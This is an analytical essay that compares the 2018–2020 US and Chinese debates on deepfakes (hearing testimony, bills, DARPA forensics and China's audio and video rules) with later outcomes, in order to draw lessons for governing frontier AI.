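# What the 2018–2020 debates on synthetic media predicted about governing frontier AI

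## Synthetic media in 2018–2020 and how to check a forecast

Synthetic media are video, audio, images or text made or substantially altered with AI. Between 2018 and 2020, lawmakers and agencies in the United States, China and the European Union held their first debates about them. Witnesses forecast fake videos of candidates and fake voices on phone calls. Legislators proposed bans, labeling rules and research funding, and enacted some of these proposals. Several elections and generations of software have followed, so we can now compare the forecasts with what happened.

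The comparison is relevant to frontier AI governance, the rules and practices for the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of late 2026, developers publish safety frameworks, which name in advance the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Companies and government institutes test for such capabilities in model evaluations. Transparency laws require developers to disclose some of this work. A 2025 California act requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models. Companies also sign voluntary accords that carry no legal penalty, such as the commitments sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Much of this governance depends on forecasts, since a safety framework commits a company to act on a harm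 that has not happened yet.

### How deepfakes appeared

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit username. On 2 November 2017 a user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for software that put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam company Deeptrace. By mid-January 2018 forum members had built FakeApp, a user-friendly program for running the algorithm, as a reporter recalled in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the software's source code went up on GitHub, where other programmers kept improving it.

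Ajder and colleagues counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 in the summer of 2019. Pornography made up 96 percent of the second count, and every person depicted on the five pornographic sites they analysed was a woman. Deeptrace, which published the survey, sold detection software and so had a commercial interest in the subject. The survey also relied on known deepfake sites and channels and on searches for the word "deepfake", so it would miss a political forgery meant to pass as real.

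### How the early tools worked

*The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) describes the original Reddit tool as one encoder paired with two decoders. An encoder is a neural network that compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from the code. To replace a performer's face with an actress's, the user collects many pictures of both. The encoder processes all of them, but one decoder learns to rebuild only the performer's face and the other only the actress's. Because both faces share an encoder, the code captures what they have in common, such as the angle of the head or the shape of an open mouth. The user then encodes a frame of the performer and runs the code through the actress's decoder. The decoder produces her face with the performer's expression, and the program pastes it into the frame and repeats the process for the next one.

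Later versions added a second kind of network to judge the result. The idea comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture. Another, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and gives each a probability of being real. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator so that its scores come closer to the truth, and the next adjusts the generator so that its pictures score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. In symbols:

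$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real picture, $z$ the random input, $G(z)$ the picture that the generator makes from it, and $D$ the discriminator's probability that a picture is real. Training pushes the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives a picture the score $p_{data}/(p_{data}+p_g)$, where $p_{data}$ and $p_g$ measure how common such a picture is among real and generated pictures. A picture three times as common among the real ones scores 0.75. If the generator matched the real distribution exactly, every picture would score one half and the discriminator could do no better than chance. This theorem assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and the inventors acknowledged that they had no such guarantee in practice. The design still creates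 a problem for defenders, because a forger who can run a detector can often train a generator to fool it.

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google voice-cloning system made of three separately trained networks. The first converts about five seconds of a person's speech into a list of numbers representing the voice. The second uses those numbers and a written text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of which sound frequencies occur when. The third turns the spectrogram into sound. Listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. On the cleaner of two datasets, imitations of speakers new to the system scored 4.20 for naturalness, against 4.49 for real recordings. For likeness to the target speaker, the imitations scored 3.28, while two real clips of the same person scored 4.67 and clips of two different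 people of the same gender scored 2.25. So in 2018 a few seconds of audio were enough to produce a fluent voice that resembled its target only moderately. A year and a half later the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, wrote of "near-perfect" voice clones made from a brief snippet.

By 2019 laboratories were well ahead of hobbyists. *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that could animate a face from eight frames of video or even a single picture, after lengthy training on other people's videos. Products sold to the public were cruder. Ajder and colleagues found a website that needed 250 photographs and two days of processing, other sellers who charged as little as $2.99 per video, and cloned speech at $10 for 50 words. Many downloadable programs still required some programming and a powerful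 graphics processor. In October, Ajder told Fortune (2019) that most deepfake videos could not yet fool most people.

### Deepfake and cheapfake

From here on, "deepfake" means synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. A cheapfake is misleading media made with ordinary editing, without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the second term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* and also applied it to tricks that need no software, such as hiring a lookalike or presenting footage of one event as another.

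A clip from May 2019 became the standard example of a cheapfake. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at a conference on 22 May, and a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of the speech in which she seemed to slur. Somebody had slowed the recording to about 75 percent speed and apparently adjusted the pitch to hide the change, according to analyses cited in The Independent's *'Sexist' videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*. The clip had at least 2.4 million views within two days, according to *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (Valverde, 2019), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. YouTube deleted the clip. Facebook left it up but labelled it false and limited its spread.

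Even specialists confused the videos. Ajder and colleagues wrote that President Trump's account had retweeted the slowed clip, but Valverde showed that Trump had tweeted a different video, a Fox Business compilation of Pelosi stumbling over words. The compilation was selective, but nobody had altered her voice.

Two weeks later, the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, working with a company called Canny, posted a deepfake on Instagram in which Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, boasts of controlling "billions of people's stolen data". Canny's engineers trained an algorithm on 21 seconds of a real 2017 address and on footage of a voice actor, then rebuilt Zuckerberg's face to match the actor's facial movements, according to Vice's *This Deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg Tests Facebook's Fake Video Policies*. The video was fairly convincing with the sound off, but the voice was clearly an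 impression. It was part of an art installation, and its caption named the technology. Posters said the target was Zuckerberg's power over personal data. Facebook left this video up too, the Associated Press reported in PBS NewsHour's *'Deepfakes,' manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019).

The video that led viewers to call a politician drunk was made without AI, while the AI-made video was satire that disclosed how it was made. Whether someone used AI is a separate question from whether someone deceived the public, but forecasts about deepfakes often confused the two.

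Definitions also change what gets counted, so two surveys that use different ones can report very different totals for the same year. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, included text among synthetic media when he testified to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019, according to the transcript of *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). That spring, a LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones" used a photograph that experts judged to be AI-generated. The profile is synthetic media but not a deepfake on the definition above, because it didn't impersonate a real person. Mirsky and Lee would count it as a deepfake, because their definition includes any believable output of a deep neural network. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Zolynski's *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (2026), is broader in a different way and covers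 objects, places and events that resemble existing ones.

### Main events, 2018–2020

| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | EU | Facebook, Google and Twitter sign the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation |
| 21 December 2018 | US | Senator Ben Sasse introduces the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act |
| 12 June 2019 | US | Representative Yvette Clarke introduces the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act |
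| 13 June 2019 | US | The House Intelligence Committee holds a hearing on deepfakes |
| 1 September 2019 | US | A Texas law against deceptive election deepfakes takes effect |
| 3 October 2019 | US | California's governor signs one law on election deepfakes and another on sexual ones |
| November 2019 | China | The Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issue rules for online audio and video |
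| 20 December 2019 | US | The president signs a defence act that orders a report on foreign use of deepfakes |
| 1 January 2020 | China | The audio and video rules take effect |
| 28 January 2020 | US | The FTC holds a workshop on voice cloning |
| 19 February 2020 | EU | The European Commission publishes its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence |
| 28 May 2020 | China | The National People's Congress adopts a Civil Code that protects people against digital forgery of their likeness |
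| 15 December 2020 | EU | The Commission proposes the Digital Services Act |
| 23 December 2020 | US | The president signs an act funding research on the output of generative adversarial networks |

### How to check a forecast

A threat forecast is a claim that a named kind of harm will occur, with a stated or implied date and something observable that would confirm it. Warnings given at hearings rarely take that form, so checking one starts with restating it as a claim, a date and an observable sign. The forecast is borne out if the harm occurred by the date, borne out late if the same harm occurred afterwards, not borne out if it had still not occurred by December 2026, and untestable if no observation could settle the question. If the speaker neither stated nor implied a date, the limit is December 2026 and the "late" mark does not apply.

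Confirming a forecast takes more than someone's claim that the predicted event happened. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to fraudsters after a call in what sounded like the voice of the parent company's chief executive. The firm's insurer said the voice was synthetic, but nobody released a recording. Ajder and colleagues included that caveat when they reported the case. Under a strict standard, it would not count as a confirmed voice-clone fraud, though it may well have been one.

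The best-known warning of the period came from Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. He opened the June 2019 hearing by urging social media companies to adopt policies immediately rather than in 2021, "after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". Earlier that month, he had named a more specific fear, that Russia would release a fake video of one of the candidates (CNN, 2019). His opening statement also described scenarios in which a hacker forges a recording of two world leaders and a troll farm floods social media with machine-written news. These warnings can be rewritten as four entries.

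| Claim | Date | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Viral deepfakes pollute the US elections | 3 November 2020 | A deepfake with millions of views that many people took for real, and that analysts traced to AI |
| Russia releases a deepfake of a candidate | 3 November 2020 | The same, plus attribution to Russia by investigators |
| A hacker circulates forged audio of two leaders | "2020 and beyond" | A recording that analysts showed to be synthetic |
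| A troll farm publishes machine-written news at scale | "2020 and beyond" | A network of accounts whose text investigators traced to a model |

Some of this is judgement. "Millions of views" is the measure Schiff used for the Pelosi clip when he called it a preview. "Polluted" is harder to interpret. If it meant that deepfakes changed the result, the claim is probably untestable, because nobody can rerun an election without them. Evidence can settle the weaker reading in the table, that a forgery circulated widely among people who believed it. Schiff's warning was also conditional on the companies doing nothing, and Facebook announced a ban on some deceptive deepfakes in January 2020. If the harm failed to appear, the ban might be the reason, or the danger might never have been close. The mark records only what happened, so explaining the cause would take separate evidence.

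The kind of harm and the date need separate marks because a single verdict can overlook either one. Someone who asks only whether deepfakes had done serious harm by the end of 2020 will answer yes, but because of a harm Schiff did not forecast. At the same hearing, the law professor Danielle Citron described the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who stayed offline for months after a fake sex video showing her face spread across India in April 2018. That harm came before Schiff's warning and had nothing to do with an American election. Someone who asks only whether a deepfake has ever misled voters may also answer yes, based on a case from years later and perhaps from another country. The definitions matter too, because a checker who counted the Pelosi clip as a deepfake would mark the forecast as fulfilled three weeks before Schiff made it.

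A wrong date can also lead to a wrong remedy. Rules written in 2019 for a crisis expected in 2020 were designed around software that often required hundreds of photographs and some skill. By July 2024, according to *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, anyone with basic technical literacy could make a deepfake by typing a short prompt. If the predicted harm had arrived only then, the rules would have targeted the wrong tools even though lawmakers were right about the danger.

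## What the US Congress was told and what it enacted

Schiff's warning about 2020 was one of many forecasts that Congress heard in 2019, several of which had nothing to do with elections. The first came from the intelligence agencies. In January, Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, presented their annual Worldwide Threat Assessment to the Senate. In it, the agencies judged that foreign adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. One clumsy attempt by one government would be enough to make this forecast correct, so it gave legislators little help in deciding how much protection to fund.

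The House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 13 June was more specific. The witnesses were Clark, of the AI company OpenAI; Citron, who taught law at the University of Maryland; David Doermann, a computer scientist who had run a media forensics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and Clint Watts, who studied disinformation at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank. Clark (2019), Citron (2019) and Watts (2019) filed written statements under the hearing's title, *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, which are often more precise than their spoken testimony.

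### What the witnesses forecast

Schiff's first scenario was a state-backed actor making a fake video of a candidate accepting a bribe, in order to sway an election. He then described a forged recording of two leaders and machine-written news. Near the end of the hearing, he said such fakes would be hard to rebut because a politician has no alibi for a phone call that could have taken place at any time, and may not have one for a video either. Doermann agreed that in some cases no forensic tool would settle the matter, according to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript.

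Citron's best-known scenario depends on timing. The night before a company's initial public offering, a video appears in which the chief executive seems to admit that the company is insolvent (or, in her written version, commits a crime). Someone debunks the video within days, but investors have already reacted. In her election scenario, a shocking fake of a candidate in a tight race appears the night before the vote. Even if an expert could expose them, the fakes only have to fool people until they make a decision they can't take back. A detector would therefore help only if it were quick and somebody ran it. Doermann testified that an analyst with the right hardware could check one suspect video in 15 or 20 minutes, but that doing so at scale was difficult.

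The written statement adds other possible fakes: a police chief endorsing the mistreatment of Freddie Gray, who died in Baltimore police custody, an Army general burning a Koran, and a fake that wrecks a diplomatic negotiation. Citron gave no date for any of these except the election fake, but she described sexual deepfakes as a harm people were already suffering. Besides Ayyub, she wrote about Noelle Martin, an Australian whose photographs someone pasted into pornography and who later found a deepfake sex video of herself. Police told Martin they could do nothing. Two members, Mike Quigley and Denny Heck, asked about victims like these. Most of the other questions concerned foreign governments, elections and the platforms.

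Watts expected deepfakes to cause violence. He testified that they could soon bring crowds into the streets over things that had never happened, and that American diplomats and troops abroad would be prime targets. He named three past episodes, at the embassy in Cairo, the consulate in Benghazi and Incirlik Air Base in Turkey, that fake audio or video could have made far more damaging. As evidence that this was already happening, he cited false WhatsApp messages in India that had fuelled violence, but people can spread rumours like these without AI. His forecast is therefore that deepfakes would increase such violence, and confirming it would take evidence that a synthetic file started a riot that an ordinary rumour would not have.

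He also cautioned the committee against looking only overseas, because the greatest threat might come "from home" and from oligarchs, corporations, political action groups, public relations firms and well-funded activists in the private sector. He said foreign governments could then spread American fakes. He was very worried about a fake video of voting systems breaking down on election day 2020.

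Doermann described the most elaborate threat. While he ran the DARPA programme, he had worried that an adversary would one day be able to fabricate an entire event with little effort, and he thought that day was not far off. The fabricated evidence might include photographs of the scene from several angles, video that seemed to come from different phones, and matching written reports. These would corroborate one another, and unrest or retaliation could follow before anyone disproved them.

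Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether the committee should expect a related threat, undetectable deepfakes, within one, two, five or ten years. Doermann talked about how compression destroys forensic evidence but gave no number, and a few minutes later Terri Sewell pointed out that he hadn't answered. None of the four witnesses attached a probability to any forecast. Their main claims, restated in the same form as Schiff's, are below.

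| Speaker | Claim | Date | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citron | A fake of a chief executive damages a share offering | None given | A synthetic recording circulates just before a listing and investors react before anyone debunks it |
| Watts | Synthetic media set off crowd violence | "near and short term" | Investigators trace an outbreak to a file that analysts showed to be synthetic |
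| Watts | Domestic and private actors pose a greater threat than foreign states | None given | A count of harmful fakes by who made them |
| Watts | People stop trying to tell fact from fiction and withdraw from public life | 2029 to 2034 | Falling participation, with evidence that fakes contributed |
| Doermann | An adversary fabricates a whole event | "not very far in the future" | Matching fake images, video and text about something that never happened |

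The prediction in the fourth row can't be judged wrong in 2026, because Watts told the committee to look for this apathy over the next 10 to 15 years. The last row is stricter than what Doermann said, since he spoke of what adversaries would be *able* to do. A laboratory demonstration would be enough to confirm that weaker claim, even if nobody used the capability.

### What they proposed, and what members doubted

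Clark proposed five measures. Platforms would build detection tools and warn each other about fakes, as companies already do with cyberattacks. The government would spend more on detection research. It would also measure the technology's progress by reading scientific papers and published code, which it could have been doing for several years. Researchers would develop norms for when and how to release their work. The fifth measure was public education about AI, because the others wouldn't work if people didn't know the technology existed.

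Clark's written statement focused on measurement. His answer to how well AI systems could make fakes, and how well other systems could catch them, was "we don't know!" He argued that capabilities advance faster than policy and that a government can't respond quickly to something it isn't watching. He suspected that large-scale regulation would come eventually but wanted better information first. He also wrote that if society could respond to fake media, it would be better placed to respond to "other, future AI capabilities". His employer, OpenAI, had an interest here, as it was then releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, and Clark was recommending the practice to others.

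One example in the statement needs no AI policy. Clark suggested protecting people from phone scams that use cloned voices by making it harder for criminals to disguise the number they are calling from.

Watts made six recommendations, the first of which was a law barring American officials, elected representatives and agencies from creating or distributing faked content. He also wanted digital signatures that record the date, time and place of a recording, which the government could use on its own footage. In 2016, he said, Russian state-sponsored outlets spread false stories of trouble at Incirlik, and the government should be able to answer such stories by turning on cameras at the base and showing that nothing was happening. Himes objected that someone who can make a deepfake can also fake the feed between the camera and the screen. Watts replied that this was why the signatures mattered,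 but conceded that the technology wasn't quite ready. His other proposals were common standards for platforms, consistent labels, intelligence on adversaries with prepared responses, and public education.

Citron wanted to change Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Only a service with reasonable moderation practices would keep the protection. A court would look at how the company handled abuse overall, not at one decision about one video. Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, objected that everything would then depend on how "reasonable" was defined. Citron answered that negligence law has always worked that way, and that a decade of content moderation had produced practices to judge by. Peter Welch asked who would owe a duty of care if a fake video destroyed a share offering. She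 said the maker would, but the platform would owe nothing under existing law.

The witnesses disagreed about removal. Citron thought platforms should by default remove manipulated impersonations once they identify them, and that Facebook should have removed the slowed Pelosi clip. Watts wanted platforms to flag whatever was spreading unusually fast, have people review it, and then label it or limit its reach. A rule against all manipulated content would also cover an example he mentioned, a satirical Onion story with doctored pictures in which Joe Biden waxes his car outside the White House.

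Himes said Citron's view of the Pelosi clip was one of the scarier things he had heard that morning, because there had to be a difference between the Russians posting such a video and *Mad* magazine publishing it as satire. He added that politicians "richly deserve being satirized". His time ran out before Citron could answer, but she later called the fake Zuckerberg video satire and said Facebook was right to keep it. Her rule therefore depends on context. She would have removed the Pelosi clip, which was made with ordinary editing, and kept the Zuckerberg video, which was made with AI, so software that only recognises AI output could not apply her rule.

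In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false, but all the justices accepted that the government may regulate falsehoods that cause certain harms. Citron relied on that distinction and excluded parody and satire from her proposals. A federal ban would therefore need to define a harm or a wrongful intent, and most of the bills Congress considered did.

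Heck, a Washington Democrat, asked who should do the labelling. Citron suggested the creator, on the model of disclosure rules for campaign advertising. When Heck asked about creators abroad, she agreed that the United States would have no jurisdiction over them. Heck added that someone could make a fake in America, send it to a foreigner and have it sent back. He doubted that fact-checks would fill the gap, because a relative of his had shared an invented story about congressional pensions that he could have checked on the fact-checking site Snopes. Watts suggested that sanctions on individual hackers and propagandists might partly address the jurisdiction problem by making skilled people reluctant to work for troll farms, though he admitted this would be hard to carry out.

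Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, thought some of the proposals were close to impossible to implement. Congress could easily forbid the US government to make fakes, he said, but it couldn't control the other six billion people on Earth. This led him to ask whether the code for making deepfakes should be public. His objection is strong against rules that bind forgers, but weaker against Clark's measurement, Watts's signatures or Citron's conditions on platforms, because American law can reach those who would have to carry them out.

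### DARPA's forensics research

Doermann joined DARPA in late 2013, and his programme there, Media Forensics (MediFor), was already under way when researchers published the work behind deepfake face-swapping software. DARPA set it up because analysts checking suspect images by hand couldn't keep pace with the number of manipulated ones. Its software looks for traces of editing, such as metadata that doesn't fit the picture or signs that a file was compressed, changed and compressed again. It was meant to report exactly what someone had done to a file and rate the manipulation on a numerical scale.

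A report of that kind leaves a person to make the hardest judgement, which is whether a modification matters. Doermann disliked the word "authentication" because people crop or recolour nearly everything they post. Adding a flower to a photograph and replacing a face are both modifications, but only the face replacement is likely to matter.

He expected the tools to become less effective. He testified that existing tools reliably caught the output of particular programs, but only because forgers had concentrated on fooling viewers and had not yet tried to hide the evidence. Posting a low-resolution copy could destroy much of that evidence. DARPA's next programme, Semantic Forensics, announced in 2019, also looked for mistakes of meaning, such as a generated face with mismatched earrings. These mistakes can survive compression, but better generators stop making them. The programme also worked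 on attributing a file to its source and judging whether its purpose was malicious.

### Bills that would have imposed duties

Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, had introduced the first deepfake bill six months before the hearing. The *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018*, S. 3805, defined a deep fake as an audiovisual record created or altered in a way that would lead a reasonable observer to mistake it for an authentic record of someone's speech or conduct. The definition doesn't mention AI, so the slowed Pelosi clip might well have met it.

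The offence was narrower, covering only people who made a deep fake to distribute it, or distributed one knowing it was a deep fake, and who intended the distribution to facilitate a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation). The maximum sentence was two years in prison, or ten if one could reasonably expect the fake to affect an election, foreign relations or another government proceeding, or to facilitate violence. The bill also protected platforms that removed fakes in good faith, and exempted anything the First Amendment protects.

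Because the intended conduct had to be unlawful already, the bill would mostly have added a federal penalty to existing wrongs. It might have applied to an American who made the bribery video Schiff described, but a foreign intelligence officer would have been as hard to prosecute as before. Sasse introduced the bill on 21 December 2018, days before that Congress ended and too late for it to advance. GovInfo (2018), the government's official publishing site, lists no action after the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day.

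Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced H.R. 3230, the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, the day before the hearing. The bill relied on disclosure. It would have required anyone making a deepfake for distribution to embed a digital watermark and, according to *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, an assessment of the bill, to state in text or audio that the depiction was false. Failure to comply would have been a crime, and victims could have sued. For pornography, fakes of candidates, incitement to violence and fraud, the bill set fines of up to $150,000 and prison terms of up to five years (Howard and Shapiro 2020, *Dealing with deepfakes*).

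The bill's weakness, which Heck identified, is that a foreign troll farm would ignore the watermark requirement that a law-abiding film studio would follow. Technology experts doubted that the bill would stop meddling in the next election, the Washington Examiner reported that month in *Bill won't stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts*. One clause went some way towards reaching makers whom no court could find by letting victims sue *in rem*, meaning against a thing rather than a person.

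All 29 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB3230* (2019), and the bill died in a House subcommittee. Clarke reintroduced it in 2021 and again in September 2023. The 2023 version would still have required creators to watermark deepfakes (Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke, 2023), but it also died, according to AGORA's *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023).

Two further proposals dealt only with elections. On 23 October 2019, Lynch (2019) proposed amending H.R. 4617, the *Stopping Harmful Interference in Elections for A Lasting Democracy Act*, to prohibit deepfakes within 60 days of a federal election, with exemptions. H.R. 6088, introduced on 4 March 2020, used the same 60-day window. It covered deceptive recordings of a candidate distributed with actual malice, the legal standard for knowing or reckless falsehood, and with intent to injure the candidate's reputation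 or deceive voters. Its four sponsors were all Democrats, and it died in committee (LegiScan, *US HB6088*, 2020). Lynch's amendment did not become law either. California had passed a law similar to H.R. 6088 five months before that bill was introduced.

### Bills that ordered studies

The Deepfake Report Act would have required much less. Derek Kilmer introduced the House version, H.R. 3600, on 28 June 2019 with three co-sponsors, according to the Congressional Record (2019). One of them was Will Hurd, a Republican who had questioned the witnesses two weeks earlier. Rob Portman introduced the Senate version, S. 2065, on 9 July. The Department of Homeland Security would have had to report on the technology within 200 days and every 18 months after that, according to WilmerHale's *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of "Deepfake" Videos* (2019). The reports would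 have covered how people made and detected fakes and whether the law needed to change.

The Deepfake Report Act of 2019 covered "digital content forgery", the use of emerging technologies to fabricate or manipulate audio, images or text with intent to mislead. Sasse's definition did not include text, so this bill came closer to covering the troll farm Schiff described. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored it in the Senate, according to BillTrack50. The Senate passed it and the House sent it to a subcommittee on 29 October 2019, where it did not advance further (LegiScan, *Deepfake Report Act of 2019*, 2019).

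Congress put the same idea into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which orders Homeland Security to report on digital content forgery every year for five years, although a bill tracker marks the original bill as dead. Defence authorisation acts set Pentagon policy and pass every year, so members often attach unrelated measures that would struggle to get a vote of their own. The same act also enacted a proposal for a Pentagon study of the online exploitation of service members and their families, which Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (2020) had listed among four pending federal bills.

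The preceding year's defence act, which the president signed on 20 December 2019, was the first to deal with deepfakes. Howard and Shapiro list three orders in it to the director of national intelligence. The director had to report to Congress each year on the national security risks of deepfakes and on foreign governments' actual or potential use of them. The director also had to notify Congress of any foreign attempt to use deepfakes to interfere in American elections or politics, and to start a competition for technology that detects deepfakes automatically, with awards of up to $5 million.

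The notification clause partly addresses a complaint raised at the hearing. Watts had told Hurd that social media companies sometimes waited years for the government to confirm who was behind an operation. The clause provides for notice to Congress, but not to the companies or voters.

The House Science Committee heard testimony on synthetic media on 26 September 2019 from Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid, computer scientists who work on detecting fakes, and Camille François of the analysis company Graphika, according to Future Caucus' *Addressing Deepfakes* (2019). In December the House passed H.R. 4355, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, or IOGAN Act, according to Security Magazine's *Bill to Combat 'Deepfake' Technology Passes U.S. House of Representatives* (2019). The act directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content and information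 authenticity. The Senate's version, S. 2904, became law on 23 December 2020. The president vetoed the defence act for fiscal 2021 the same day, for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

| Measure | What it would do | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act (S. 3805) | Punish makers and knowing distributors | Died in committee |
| DEEPFAKES Accountability Act (H.R. 3230) | Make creators watermark and disclose | Died in committee |
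| Lynch amendment to H.R. 4617 | Ban deepfakes near federal elections | Did not become law |
| Deepfakes in Federal Elections Prohibition Act (H.R. 6088) | Ban deceptive recordings of candidates near federal elections | Died in committee |
| Deepfake clauses in the fiscal 2020 defence act | Order intelligence reports, notifications and a detection prize | Enacted December 2019 |
| IOGAN Act (H.R. 4355, S. 2904) | Direct federal science agencies to support research | Enacted December 2020 |
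| Deepfake Report Act (S. 2065, H.R. 3600) | Order Homeland Security reports | Died alone; enacted in substance in January 2021 |
| Study of online exploitation of service members | Order a Pentagon study | Enacted in the fiscal 2021 defence act |

### Why only the studies passed

Congress enacted some form of all four measures that ordered government research or reporting, but none of the four that would have bound people outside government. It also did not enact Citron's proposed condition on platform immunity or Watts's proposed ban on officials making fakes, although Stewart had said the government was the one party that was easy to control.

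Congress may have been following Clark's advice to learn before regulating. His written statement recommended both research funding and government-backed competitions, and reports on the state of the technology are a rough form of the measurement he wanted. Alternatively, studies may have been all Congress could agree on. They raise no First Amendment problem and cost little, whereas the election bans and the watermark bill had sponsors from only one party. Eight measures are too few to show which explanation is right, particularly since the studies were also easier to pass as part of defence acts. Clarke's experience fits the second explanation a little better. If Congress had been waiting for information, one might expect the proposals to change as it learned more, but her 2023 bill had the same central remedy as her 2019 bill.

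The timing would have disappointed Schiff, because only the fiscal 2020 defence act became law before the 2020 election. The IOGAN Act became law seven weeks after the election, and the Homeland Security mandate on 1 January 2021.

The statutes show what Congress asked of the agencies, but not whether the reports arrived on time, anyone won the prize money, or lawmakers used what they received. Howard and Shapiro described the fiscal 2020 clauses five weeks after the president signed them, too early for any of the three to have produced results. Delay alone could matter for a detection prize, since Doermann had told lawmakers that the tools of 2019 would become less effective as forgers learned to cover their traces.

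## China: from the 2019 video rules to rules for generative AI

By the end of 2019, while Congress was ordering reports, three Chinese agencies had issued rules requiring platforms to label AI-made video, look for it and remove some of it. Over the next seven years, regulators extended most of these duties to software that generates text, and then to chatbots that act as companions.

### The ZAO app

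ZAO, a face-swapping app from the Chinese dating-app company Momo, appeared on Friday 30 August 2019. Users uploaded a selfie and saw their face on an actor in a film clip. MIT Technology Review reported that one photograph was enough and that by Sunday ZAO was the most downloaded free entertainment app in Apple's Chinese store. Many other face-swapping tools still needed hundreds of photographs.

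People objected to ZAO's first user agreement, which gave the developers free use of uploaded photographs forever and let them pass that right to others without asking. By Sunday the messaging platform WeChat had blocked links to ZAO's videos (Mo and Qian, 2019, *WeChat Blocks Viral Face-Swapping App Zao*). The developers changed the agreement within days of the launch (Zhang, 2019, *Chinese Celeb Deepfake App Zao Changes Rules*).

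On 3 September 2019 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned Momo's executives. It ordered the company to review its app Zao and bring the user agreement into line with data privacy law, according to TechNode's *Regulator raps Momo over deepfake app Zao's data collection* (2019). The ministry also told Momo to prevent telecom fraud with misused data, CGTN's *Deepfake app ZAO incurs inquiry from Beijing* (2019) reported. (CGTN, a state broadcaster, said the internet regulator held the talks, but China Daily's *Experts* (2019), like TechNode, named the ministry.) None of the reported orders concerned viewers who might mistake a swapped clip for a real one, although the rules issued three months later were mainly about such viewers.

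### The audio and video rules of November 2019

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* ("Provisions on the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services") on 18 November 2019, together with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The rules cover any service that lets the public make, publish or spread audio or video online.

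A platform must verify each user's identity, for example from an identity card or mobile phone number, and must bar anyone who refuses from publishing. Platforms and users must prominently label "non-authentic" audio or video made with deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology. Neither may use such technology to make or spread fake news, and anyone who reposts audio or video news must take it from state-approved outlets.

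Platforms must also run software to look for unlawful and synthetic recordings. When they find forbidden content, they must stop its spread, delete it, keep a record and report it to the regulators. They must hold back unlabelled synthetic files until they are labelled. If someone uses AI-made images or sound to spread a rumour, the platform must publish a rebuttal. Before launching a deep-learning feature with "media attributes" or the power to mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment.

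Citron had suggested to Congress that creators should do the labelling. The Chinese rules bind platforms as well as creators, which partly answers the objection that foreign forgers will ignore the law, because platforms operating in China have to comply. Section 230 would make it hard to impose similar duties on platforms in the United States.

The labelling duty applies only to content made with AI or similar technology, so the slowed Pelosi clip would probably not have needed a label. But a separate article bans online rumours however people make them. The rules also contain no exemption for satire, unlike Citron's proposals.

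The Japan Times (2019) reported that failing to follow the rules could count as a criminal offence. But under the penalty article, regulators punish violations using older internet rules, and criminal liability follows only if the conduct is already a crime.

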